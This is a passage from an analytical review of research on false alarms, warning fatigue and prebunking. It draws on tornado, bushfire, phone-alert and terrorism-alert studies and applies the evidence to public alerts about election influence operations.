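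The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms affect protective behaviour, and they urged caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and almost a third of the respondents were over 65. The 804 respondents lived in only 17 counties, so the study compares at most 17 different ratios, far fewer than the number of respondents suggests. The ratio's correlation with sheltering was also weak, at about −0.2, so it accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in what individuals did.

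People's impressions of the false alarm ratio made no difference to what they did. About 65% of respondents rated how common false alarms were in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of the areas had a ratio above 50%. These ratings didn't reliably follow the county's actual ratio. People who trusted their local weather providers gave lower ratings, which suggests the ratings partly reflected how much people liked the forecaster.

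Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. In the summer of 2016 they surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states through four online surveys, and used zip codes to match them to their counties' tornado warning records. The average false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms, was about 87%. Around 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. But respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios.

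The actual false alarm ratio had no detectable effect on whether people said they had acted on a warning. However, people who perceived a higher ratio were more likely to say they had acted, contrary to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Each additional ten percentage points went with about 8% higher odds of having acted. This seems at odds with another finding, that people who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted. Perhaps people who pay attention to warnings are more likely both to act on them and to notice when nothing happens.

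In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) examined trust as the link between warning accuracy and public response. As Demuth and colleagues summarise the results, people in places with higher false alarm ratios perceived more false alarms, which lowered their trust in the National Weather Service. Lower trust was associated with weaker intentions to respond to a hypothetical warning. Tornadoes that forecasters missed also damaged trust.

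### Why the field studies disagree

The studies use the same phrase, "false alarms", for different measurements, and they compare these with different kinds of response.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Dow and Cutter | An earlier evacuation for a storm that missed | Evacuation for a later storm | No clear effect |
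| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Action people reported within about a month | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | The same | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Action people recalled | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | The same | Slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Actual and perceived accuracy | Trust and stated intentions | Lower trust, weaker intentions |

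The gap between actual and perceived ratios is the hardest to explain, because it is unclear how a county's ratio could change what people do if they don't know it. They might learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. But the respondents in the southeastern surveys lived in counties that averaged only about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a warning often covers only part of a county. Few households could learn the difference between a ratio of 70% and one of 90% from so little experience. The actual ratio may therefore be a proxy for some other feature of the county.

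Findings conflict even for the perceived false alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found.

Asking people what they would do is a weak substitute for observing their behaviour. Lim and colleagues asked people how false alarms would affect them, and 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55% said they would be more likely to look for further information before deciding whether to act, so at least one person in eight must have agreed with both. Another 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38% that they would second-guess them. Someone quoting only one of these answers could conclude either that false alarms make people more obedient or that they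 make people more sceptical.

If false alarms mainly make people look for more information before acting, they would do less harm to alerts about influence operations than to tornado warnings. Someone who stops to check a tornado warning may lose the time they need to take shelter, while a voter who reads an alert about a suspicious video and looks for a second source before sharing it loses almost nothing.

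A survey too small to detect an effect would not by itself explain why Trainor's results differ from Lim's. Taking the published figures at face value, Trainor's 95% confidence interval for a ten-point rise in the actual false-alarm ratio runs from 6% to 29% lower odds of acting. Lim's first pair of surveys implies a range from 3% lower to 15% higher, and the second pair from 6% lower to 13% higher, so they barely overlap with Trainor's. Trainor's interval should probably be wider, given that the data come from 17 counties. Lim's southeastern respondents also nearly all lived with very high false-alarm ratios, and a few more false alarms may not matter once people expect most warnings to come to nothing.

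*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) raises a more general objection to field studies. Forecast accuracy varies from place to place, but so do people's income, background risk and perhaps attitudes to risk. Without random assignment, researchers can't easily tell which of these affected people's responses.

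### What happens in experiments

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants managed a town's roads over many simulated winter nights. Each night, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to pay for salt. If they didn't salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. The experimenters varied how often the aid advised salting on nights that stayed above freezing.

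Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but modestly reducing false alarms didn't significantly change how often people followed the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions overall.

Stating a probability may help because it changes what counts as a mistake. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the roads will freeze and they don't, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster had told people the roads would probably stay clear. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a study of volcano forecasting, similarly argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting them as signs of raised risk. For influence operations, this would mean stating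 how confident the issuer is, as Graphika did when it attributed the Talarico videos.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested the cry-wolf effect more directly, with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. The game had ten rounds, each standing for a season:

- Participants started every round with 500 points, which they would lose if the season brought extreme weather and they had no protection.
- They saw a forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning whenever it was 60% or higher.
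- They then said how many points they would pay for protection.
- After each round they learned whether the season had been extreme. One round, chosen at random, determined their payment in real money.

The researchers assigned participants to one of three forecasting systems. One was accurate, one gave too many warnings and one gave too few. Even the accurate system produced some false alarms, since a 70% chance of extreme weather leaves a 30% chance of a normal season. Over the first nine rounds, about 25% of its warnings were false alarms, compared with about 58% for the system that gave too many. In the tenth round everybody received accurate forecasts, so any difference between the groups' responses came from what they had experienced earlier.

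| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms had a small cry-wolf effect. After a warning, people who had seen many false alarms offered about 8% less than people who had seen accurate forecasts, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the accurate-forecast group would offer more than a randomly chosen person from the false-alarm group only about 56% of the time. The probability in the forecast affected offers more than past false alarms did, and people who had seen many false alarms still offered more when that probability was higher.

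False alarms in the first three rounds weakened responses about as much as false alarms in the last three rounds before the test. The researchers conclude that lost trust in a warning doesn't return. That seems too strong, because the game took about ten minutes on average and the warnings in the error-prone group didn't improve until the final round. The experiment didn't test whether a year of accurate warnings would restore trust.

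The game also differs from ordinary life in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants knew that their forecasting system might be inaccurate and saw the outcome of every round, so they had much better information about false alarms than county residents do. But the most they could lose was £5. Someone deciding whether to take their children to the basement has more reason to heed even an unreliable warning.

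People who had received too few warnings became more cautious, whether or not the final forecast came with a warning. In real life, missed events can also damage an agency's reputation. According to the volcano study, people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified even though no eruption followed, while failures to warn of eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. With the same forecasting tools, an agency can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more events. Simmons and Sutter doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by accepting more of one error to reduce the other.

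### Near misses

The table of hits, misses and false alarms has no category for a storm that nearly hit. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning officially counts as a false alarm. But someone inside the area may see the damage to the next town on the news and feel lucky.

*False Alarms and Close Calls* (Barnes et al., 2007) proposed replacing the simple table with a range of outcomes that would separate close calls like this from plain mistakes. (Some practitioners use "near miss" differently, for a dangerous event that came without a warning but did no harm.) The damage next door shows that the danger was real and the forecaster had good reason to warn, so people who see it have little cause to trust the next warning less.

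Trainor and colleagues found some support for this when they asked respondents to explain what a false alarm was:

- About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground.
- About 35% described a warning without a good reason, and a few of these said that forecasters lied.
- About 7% thought of a test or a malfunction, such as someone pressing the wrong button.
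- About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

Most of the rest gave no reason why the event hadn't happened, or didn't know what the term meant. Many people evidently care whether a warning was reasonable as well as whether it came true. But Lim and colleagues note that some of Trainor's respondents defined a false alarm partly by the risk to their own property. So the common claim that people don't consider a warning a false alarm if the storm hits the next town is true of many people, but not everyone.

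In the southeastern counties, 87% of warnings were officially false, but residents estimated that only 39% were. Near misses probably explain part of this gap. They can't explain all of it, since people also forget warnings or never receive them. Coastal storms produce near misses too. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm in which one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres. Flooding and damage still depended on the tide, the shape of the coast and seabed, and small changes in the storm. A family that left home and came back to a dry house could reasonably have concluded either that the warning was wrong or that they had been lucky.

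False alarms caused by faulty equipment may make people slower to act. The emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, went off falsely so many times that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait and try to work out whether an alarm was real. That is only one person's account, but it fits the idea that the kind of false alarm matters. A tornado warning that comes to nothing usually arrives with dark skies and heavy rain, so people can see why it was issued, whereas a faulty siren can go off in clear weather.

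People's feelings after a false alarm may also protect the forecaster from blame. Lim and colleagues asked respondents how they felt under a tornado warning and when no tornado came. Relief rose by about 1.6 points on a five-point scale and gratitude by about 1.4, while anger hardly changed. A false alert about an influence operation would give people much less to be relieved about. If officials dismissed a genuine accusation against a candidate as a foreign fake, they would wrong the accuser and mislead every voter who believed them.

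Influence operations can have near misses too. Suppose an agency announces that a network is preparing to spread a fake video, and the platform then removes the accounts before many people see it. The public would see only that nothing much happened. Unlike a weather service, the agency couldn't point to damage in a nearby town, so it would have to publish what the platform removed and explain why the video never spread.

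When Trainor and colleagues wrote, the National Weather Service had no way to tell the public that a warning had been a false alarm, or why. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, advises agencies to explain false alarms routinely. She writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Her note is practical guidance and gives no figure for how much an explanation helps, but the advice takes little effort to follow. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network already does something similar when it marks corrections to its incident reports.

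### How large is the effect?

The British experiment gives the clearest estimate, because the researchers controlled which forecasts people saw. Raising the false alarm ratio from about 25% to 58% weakened the response to a warning by about 8%. The results of the field studies range from no effect to the large increase in casualties that Simmons and Sutter found. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms usually do some harm, but that most people keep responding even when many warnings are wrong, though even a small drop in response can lead to deaths when a warning reaches a whole city.

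For influence operations, 8% is a reasonable but very uncertain starting guess. Ignoring a suspicious video is easier than leaving home for a hurricane, so people may tolerate more false alarms. But an agency that issues alerts would start without a weather service's long record of warnings that people saw come true, and some of its mistakes would accuse the wrong people. None of these studies measured how people respond to a warning system with those disadvantages.

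## Do frequent warnings wear people out even when they are right?

An agency that eliminated false alarms would also eliminate the cry-wolf effect, but people could still stop paying attention because of warning fatigue. People who are tired of accurate alerts need fewer alerts, or ones that require less effort.

Researchers find it hard to separate the effect of frequent warnings from the effect of false ones, because places that get many warnings usually get many false ones too. A clean test would send people only accurate warnings, at different rates, and see who stopped responding. The existing evidence is messier and comes mostly from surveys and the history of one failed alert system.

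### What tired residents complain about

Australian authorities warn about bushfires repeatedly, but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty years. For the doctoral thesis *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) interviewed 36 people in fire-prone parts of Tasmania and Victoria. One had heard every year since the Ash Wednesday fires of the 1980s that the coming season would be bad, and so "never took any notice". Others predicted that their neighbours would stop listening, but didn't say that they themselves had. An emergency manager who hears many such predictions could easily overestimate warning fatigue.

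From the interviews and earlier research, Mackie drew up ten possible components of fatigue and wrote four statements about each. Then 33 residents, nearly all in Victoria, rated the statements once a month through the 2011–12 fire season. Five components went together closely enough to form a single score:

- distrust of the people issuing warnings
- a feeling of being warned too often
- experience of false alarms
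- scepticism about the warnings' accuracy and the motives behind them
- helplessness.

Worry was only weakly related to the rest, so people can apparently be tired of warnings and still afraid of fire.

Only one of the five complaints is about frequency. Someone who feels helpless needs to know what to do, and halving the number of warnings won't help with that. But the survey doesn't show that the complaints are separate causes. Residents who felt over-warned also tended to report false alarms and distrust, with correlations of about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perhaps people who distrust the fire service find any message from it excessive.

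The average fatigue score fell during the season, from 65.7 to 61.0, though Mackie had expected it to rise. The scale runs from 18 to 126 with a neutral point of 72, so the residents weren't very fatigued even at the start. The season was also extraordinarily wet, with snow on the Victorian mountains in January and the wettest March since 1900, and there were few bushfire warnings. The fall is therefore weak evidence of how a summer of frequent warnings would affect fatigue.

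Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* (2014), a summary from the research centre that funded the thesis, connects the high starting score to winter media stories about the coming season. The thesis is more tentative and has no winter measurements to test this. If the explanation is right, election alerts would face a similar problem, because the first official alert of a campaign would reach people who had already spent months reading about deepfakes.

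### Switching off phone alerts

People who are tired of emergency alerts can turn most of them off on their phones, so opt-out rates provide evidence closer to actual behaviour. American authorities have sent about 96,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts since 2012, normally with a loud tone and a vibration. RAND surveyed about 80,000 people after a national test in October 2023, and 17.5% of adults with working cell phones said they had opted out of at least one type of alert, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Seventh Report and Order and Eleventh Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025).

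People most often turned off AMBER alerts, which ask for help finding abducted children. Opt-outs were highest in states that have tended to send these alerts statewide. The French periodical Risques Infos reports an opt-out rate of 29.5% in Texas, compared with less than 5% in six other states.

This is probably the best sign that accurate warnings can wear people out. An AMBER alert usually concerns a real missing child, but a family in El Paso can't do much about a car last seen in Houston. Still, Sutton (2025), a researcher who studies warning messages, cautioned in her testimony to Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, that nobody knows whether fatigue is why people opt out. States also differ in many other ways. In *Do Alerts Really Work?*, an episode of The Alerting Authority podcast, the RAND researchers said that opt-out rates were almost three times as high among people with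 subsidised phones, and higher among young adults, but they couldn't establish why. Young adults may be better at finding the settings that turn alerts off.

*Opting Out* (Sutton and Wood, 2025) traces fatigue to the relevance and content of alerts as well as their frequency, based on what emergency managers and members of the public said about it. This fits the AMBER pattern, since an alert sent to a whole state is irrelevant to most of the people who get it.

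Opting out of alerts does more harm than ignoring one, because someone who ignores one alert may still read the next. Sutton pointed out that people who turn off phone alerts after a badly written midnight message in their own state will also miss emergency alerts when they travel. This is a strong reason to keep alerts about influence operations off the emergency phone system, since a voter annoyed by notices about fake videos might turn off tornado warnings too.

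The FCC responded to the opt-outs by letting authorities send "silent alerts", which omit the tone, the vibration or both. But it declined to give users a permanent way to silence every alert, because some users would then miss a threat that required immediate action.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

The US Homeland Security Advisory System, which ran from 2002 to 2011, is the closest precedent for routine alerts about influence operations because it was a standing public alert about a hidden human adversary. It had five levels, from green (low) to red (severe). According to a timeline from the broadcaster KION, it started at yellow on 12 March 2002 and never dropped to either of the two levels below.

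The US government first changed its terrorism threat level on 10 September 2002, raising it from yellow to orange. The *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System*, an official record, attributes the change to debriefings of a senior al-Qaeda operative, which pointed to possible attacks timed to the anniversary of 11 September. The government lowered the level to yellow two weeks later. The Transparency Policy Project counted seven moves to orange and back by early 2006.

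Seven increases in about four years isn't many, so if people grew tired of the system, the number of announcements probably wasn't the main reason. More likely, they tired of it because a warning was in force every day and they could do hardly anything about it. The Transparency Policy Project judged the warnings generally too vague to give officials, businesses or citizens a reason to protect themselves. Even the fairly detailed explanation in September 2002 concerned cells in South Asia planning car bombs and other attacks on American facilities, which gave a family in Ohio nothing to act on. Later warnings were more specific. One in August 2004 named particular buildings, including the Prudential building in Newark, where managers could at least tighten security.

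The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) that spreading vague dread without giving people anything to do was ineffective and echoed the terrorists' own tactics. A weekly bulletin containing only a warning that foreign actors are trying to deceive voters would be open to the same objection.

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) argues that the US colour-coded alert system failed because it could not persuade people to take costly precautions. The federal government can't order states and companies to act by changing a colour, so it has to convince them that the precautions are worth the cost. It can share the information behind the alert, or earn enough trust that they will act without seeing it. The system's designers did neither, because they assumed that the public would trust national leaders. When people came to suspect political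 manipulation, the system had no way to win back their trust.

People had some reason to suspect political motives behind terror warnings in the United States. The sociologist Robb Willer reported in 2004 that George W. Bush's approval ratings tended to rise after the government issued them. This doesn't show that anyone timed a warning for political effect, since people often rally behind a leader when they feel threatened. But voters can see who benefits from a warning without seeing the intelligence behind it. In 2009 an official task force found indifference to the warning system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to the text published by Security Debrief.

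In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded alerts with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Under the new system, officials issue an alert only about a particular threat, and they can send it to just the police or businesses affected. Each alert also has an end date, called a "sunset provision" in the announcement reproduced in City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. According to Sacramento Ready's county guide, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, the Secretary can amend, extend or cancel an alert before that date, and any change goes out the same way as the original.

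Under the colour-coded system, an official who lowered the level risked blame if an attack followed, so staying at yellow was always the safer choice for the official. An alert with an end date lapses unless officials can justify extending it. The stated reason also lets people judge whether a threat concerns them.

It is hard to say whether the new design reduced fatigue, because the government hardly used it. In *The Problem of Warning*, a Stanford thesis written four years after the change, Grossman (2015) found that the new system had never issued an alert. Canada has never issued its formal election announcement either. Unissued alerts can't tire the public, but they also give people no chance to learn what an alert looks like.

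### Why daily forecasts don't have the same problem

Weather services publish rain forecasts every day, and hardly anyone complains that there are too many. People look at the forecast when they want it, need to carry an umbrella at most, and know by evening whether it was right. Over five years, someone could compare more than 1,800 daily forecasts with the actual weather, but perhaps only a dozen tornado warnings.

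With that much feedback, frequent warnings can build trust. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days should see rain on about 30 of them, and regular users will get a feel for this even if they never count. This argument is based on how people learn, and there is little field evidence for it. Feedback can also reduce trust. One of Mackie's interviewees said people wouldn't take fire warnings seriously "when they look out the window and it's chucking it down with rain".

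Readers can't check an alert about an influence operation the way they check a weather forecast, by looking outside. They can't tell from a video who paid for it. Canada's weekly briefings came as regularly as a forecast, but the public couldn't check them in this way. An agency could give people a way to check by making predictions they can test. Before an election, it might say that false claims about dumped ballots are likely once counting starts, and afterwards report whether they appeared. It could also put routine updates on a page that people visit when they choose, as they do for weather forecasts, and send notifications only when people need to act.

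### Formats that ask for less attention

Weather services use several formats to avoid giving every risk the same loud warning. The evidence is better for some than for others.

Tiered warnings reserve the most urgent message for the most urgent cases. In the United States, a tornado watch covers a broad area where conditions favour tornadoes, and a warning means one appears imminent. For an election, a watch might cover the start of early voting, with a warning issued only when somebody has found an operation. But tiers work only if people know what the names mean. In a study that Sutton described to Congress, many people couldn't tell whether an "evacuation warning" or an "evacuation order" meant they should leave now. State legislatures have also created more than 40 types of named alert for missing people, including Silver, Purple and Gold.

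Impact-based wording describes what the hazard will do to people and property. For an influence operation, the wording might be "this message gives the wrong voting date", which matters more to most voters than the name of the network. Strong words can backfire. Australia added "Catastrophic" to its fire warnings after the Black Saturday fires of 2009. Some of Mackie's interviewees took it to mean another Black Saturday, and one said their reaction would be "another year another warning".

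Clear instructions have the firmest support of any warning format. Sutton lists five things every warning needs: who sent it, the hazard and its impacts, the place, the time, and what to do. Only 8.5% of phone alerts from 2012 to 2022 had all five. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that complete messages in a standard format give the best results, though this supports the complete message rather than impact wording by itself. An alert about the Talarico video could have asked people not to forward it and told them where to find the real former pupil's denial.

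Narrow targeting reduces the number of irrelevant warnings. *Geo-targeting Performance of Wireless Emergency Alerts in Imminent Threat Scenarios* (Gonzales, Kraus and colleagues, 2016) describes tornado sirens that sounded across whole counties until people ignored them, and shows that well-targeted phone alerts would reach fewer people outside the danger area. The study didn't measure whether people then responded better. Influence operations often spread by language and platform more than by county, so an issuer could target warnings by language and platform, as Canada did when it published its WeChat notice in Chinese.

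The most direct recent test was of warnings that show probabilities. In *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis, Fields (2025) showed 347 people either the usual solid red warning area or one shaded by the chance of a tornado. Each person saw three maps, which placed them near the storm, in the middle of the warning area and at its far end.

| Position in the warning area | Solid red | Shaded by probability |
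|---|---|---|
| Near the storm | 5.58 | 6.50 |
| At the far end | 4.70 | 3.50 |

*Average rating of how likely the tornado was to hit, from 1 to 7.*

Averaged over all three positions, the shaded maps produced slightly lower ratings and weaker intentions to take shelter. But the people nearest the storm took the threat more seriously and those farthest away took it less seriously, which is what a forecaster should want. This pattern also fits LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment.

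The thesis is much weaker evidence about fatigue. Fields describes concern as falling over repeated exposures, but each new map put people farther from the storm, so they had good reason to be less concerned. The thesis also reports that more fatigued people trusted forecasters more, but the survey measured trust by asking whether people agreed that failed warnings made them trust forecasters less. Unless the analysis reversed those answers, which the thesis doesn't mention, the result means that more fatigued people trusted them less. More simply, people who were more tired of tornado messages beforehand rated the tornado as less likely to hit. The difference was small, about 0.17 points for each extra point on a seven-point fatigue scale, and a correlation can't show that fatigue caused it.

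### How cheap campaigns multiply alerts

Influence operations, unlike tornadoes, can become more common when someone finds a cheaper way to produce them. In the earlier invented example, an agency issued 25 alerts in a year with 20 real operations and 200 harmless clusters of posts. Suppose the agency keeps the same threshold and accuracy, but AI cuts the cost of a campaign to a tenth and operators spend as much as before. There would then be 200 operations. Harmless clusters might also increase tenfold if ordinary users posted more AI-written material that looked coordinated.

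| | At the start | Ten times the operations | Ten times the operations and harmless clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 15 | 150 | 150 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Alerts a year | 25 | 160 | 250 |
| Alerts a week | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| False alarm ratio | 40% | 6% | 40% |

In the middle case, only 6% of the agency's alerts are false, which is a large improvement, but the public now gets about three alerts a week instead of one every two weeks. The agency's false alarm ratio would look very good even if most of its audience had stopped reading the alerts.

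Many cheap campaigns will fail to find an audience, so the agency need not notify people about every operation it catches. If one in ten of 150 operations reaches many voters, it could send notifications about those 15 and list the other 135 on a public page. It could also issue one notice per operator. By VIGINUM's 2025 count, one alert per operation would have meant 77 alerts about Storm-1516 alone. A single running notice about the group, with an end date and an update when a new fake started to spread, would have interrupted people far less often. It would still have to describe each important fake, since a voter who has just seen a video needs to know about that video.

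## Does prebunking work outside the laboratory?

Storm-1516 used a fake accuser against Tim Walz in 2024 and another against James Talarico in 2026. Prebunking aims to teach voters to recognise this kind of trick in advance, so that they might not need a separate alert about each video. Google and its partners have shown prebunking videos to well over 100 million people. Researchers have tested some of these campaigns on real platforms and mostly found smaller effects than in the laboratory.

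Most prebunks use inoculation, a method that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a vaccine. The method first warns people that somebody is about to mislead them, which gives them a reason to defend themselves. It then shows them a weakened example of the misleading message and refutes it, which gives them an argument to use when they meet the message at full strength.

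Early inoculations prepared people for particular arguments. A modern version might prepare readers for the false claim that climate scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. More recently, researchers have more often taught people to recognize manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. One 90-second video illustrates the false dichotomy with a line from *Star Wars*, "Only a Sith deals in absolutes", according to the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*.

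Prebunking probably works better when someone can predict the specific claim people will encounter. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which inoculations against specific content had larger effects than inoculations against manipulation techniques. They suggest that specific content is easier to remember. But inoculation against a technique doesn't depend on a correct prediction, and it can be reused.

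### What a warning does by itself

An alert may not have room for an example and a refutation, so it matters how well a warning works alone. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined decades of experiments, excluding inoculation studies, in which researchers told people that they were about to meet an argument against their views. Across 17 comparisons, the message moved warned people an average of 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people, and 16 of the 17 results were in that direction. But seven comparisons with people who never received the message suggest that the protection was only partial, with warned people still moving towards the message's position by about 0.21 standard deviations.

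The resistance seems to depend on people having a chance to think. In three experiments, researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the resistance disappeared. Results were mixed when they also added a delay. Every warning in the analysis came within 15 minutes of the message, whereas a voter might read an alert in the morning and see the video that evening, after a day of distractions.

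Warnings can also backfire before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, people had moved towards the speaker's position by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think people agreed early to avoid feeling gullible later, mainly on topics that didn't matter much to them. This could be a reason for caution, since many readers of an alert will never see the fake. But the warnings in these studies gave only the topic, the speaker's position or the intention to persuade, while an alert that calls a video fake also gives people a reason to reject it.

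### Three advertising campaigns

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the first large field test, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They had made five videos with Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. In six online experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. For the field test, the researchers then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube ads.

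About 5.4 million Americans were shown one of the ads, and 967,347 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube offered a random 30% of those viewers a single question about which manipulation technique, if any, a headline contained. A control group of similar users who had not seen a video answered the same questions. In total, 22,632 people answered, about half of them in the control group.

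Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than controls, at a cost of about five cents per view. The effect size, 0.09 on a standard scale for comparing proportions, implies at most one extra correct answer for every 20 people or so. This was just below 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them. The false-dichotomy video exceeded that threshold, but the emotional-language video didn't. The gain was still large by advertising standards. Google told the University of Cambridge that YouTube ads typically raise brand awareness by no more than about 1%.

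Google and Jigsaw ran a much bigger campaign around the June 2024 European Parliament election with Moonshot, a company that works against online harms. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes three animated videos about scapegoating, discrediting people and taking material out of context. The videos ran as ads in five countries, mainly targeted people aged 45 and over, and reached more than 120 million people. In four of the countries, 304,565 participants each answered one question in a YouTube survey within 48 hours of the video.

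Viewers detected the techniques 1.53% more often than controls. One video had no effect in Germany, and two had none in Poland. The organisers multiplied the gains by the audience and concluded the campaign had helped at least 1.5 million people. This estimate assumes that everyone who got an ad learned as much as the people who took the survey. The organisers later tested the videos online with over 19,000 people and reported a very similar gain of 1.61%. But they got this figure by dividing the laboratory gains by six, a ratio from earlier research. Dividing by four would have given 2.4%, so the match is weak confirmation. In the online test, the scapegoating video helped people with a high level of education much more than people with a low level (3.7% against 0.6%).

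The most impressive result comes from Instagram, where van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second ad to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 in February 2025 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). The ad warned about emotional manipulation and used an invented headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer" as a weakened example of it. Jigsaw funded the work.

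Between one and ten days later, users could answer a quiz about another headline, with "fearmongering" and "false dilemma" as the only options. About 60% of the treated group chose correctly, compared with 38% of the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the researchers polled both groups again, probably reaching different people, and the gap was 22 points.

| Campaign | People who got the ad | Quiz answers | Time after the video | Gain |
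|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, United States | About 5.4 million | 22,632 | Up to 24 hours | About 5% |
| European election | Over 120 million | 304,565 | Up to 48 hours | 1.53% |
| Instagram, United Kingdom | 375,597 | 806 | 1 to 10 days | 21 points |
| Instagram follow-up | The same campaign | 676 | Five months | 22 points |

### Who answers the quizzes

The Instagram ad was the shortest of the videos, but its measured effect was several times larger than the others'. Differences in how people entered the two groups probably explain much of this. To count as treated, users had to watch at least half of the ad, and only 45,285 (12%) did. Fewer than 1% of those answered the quiz. Users in the control group only had to answer the quiz, and about 0.3% did. The treated group was therefore limited to people who chose to watch an educational ad, while the control group was not.

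Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated users may have been more likely to watch. They think the bias from choosing to answer the quiz is the same in both groups, but the treated group's response rate was more than twice as high. The treated group also clicked about three times as often on a link to learn more about prebunking. The researchers attribute these clicks to the video, but the people who watch such ads could equally have been more interested in the subject already, and the difference in click rates was still almost as large five months later.

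Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow random assignment, so the researchers grouped users by birth month, with those born in April, July or October as controls. This is a sensible substitute, since people born in April are unlikely to be worse at spotting manipulation than people born in June. But the groups became much less comparable when the researchers excluded the 88% of the ad group who didn't watch enough of the ad, and nobody from the control group.

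Testing everyone who got the ad would have avoided the problem but diluted the effect so much that the researchers would have needed many more answers. If the 21-point gain is real for the 12% who watched, and nobody else learned anything, the average gain across everyone who got the ad is roughly 2.6 points. The YouTube trial had a similar filter, since only about 18% of people watched for 30 seconds, and the same calculation gives a gain of about one point. These rough estimates are much closer to the European result and are probably a better guide to a campaign's effect on a whole electorate.

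The quiz may also overstate the video's effect. In the Instagram control group, 62% chose "false dilemma" for a headline meant to show fearmongering, though random guessing would be right half the time. Many of them may not have known the terms, and a video can teach people a term without making them harder to fool. Because the YouTube and Instagram quizzes used only manipulative headlines, the results can't show whether viewers got better at spotting manipulation or just became more suspicious of headlines in general.

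### From recognising to sharing

A quiz question also prompts people to look for manipulation, and people scrolling through a feed get no such prompt. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, therefore studied what people posted on Twitter (now X). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two campaigns, in September 2021 and September 2022. Both used a 30-second video on emotional language that had done well in earlier experiments.

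To find people likely to encounter misinformation, the researchers selected followers of accounts with at least one tweet that Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking scheme, had classified as misleading. One group's ads carried the inoculation video, and the other's carried a video about how children learn. Each group had 100,000 accounts in the first study and about 324,000 in the second. The researchers expected the inoculation group to post and retweet less content expressing anger or fear, and fewer links to unreliable news sites.

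They found neither. In the first study, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to a site that NewsGuard rated unreliable. In the second, the groups hardly differed from hour to hour in their use of anger, fear and sadness, and the few significant differences were in the wrong direction. A follow-up survey to the first study also found no improvement in recognising manipulation, but it had only 68 valid responses.

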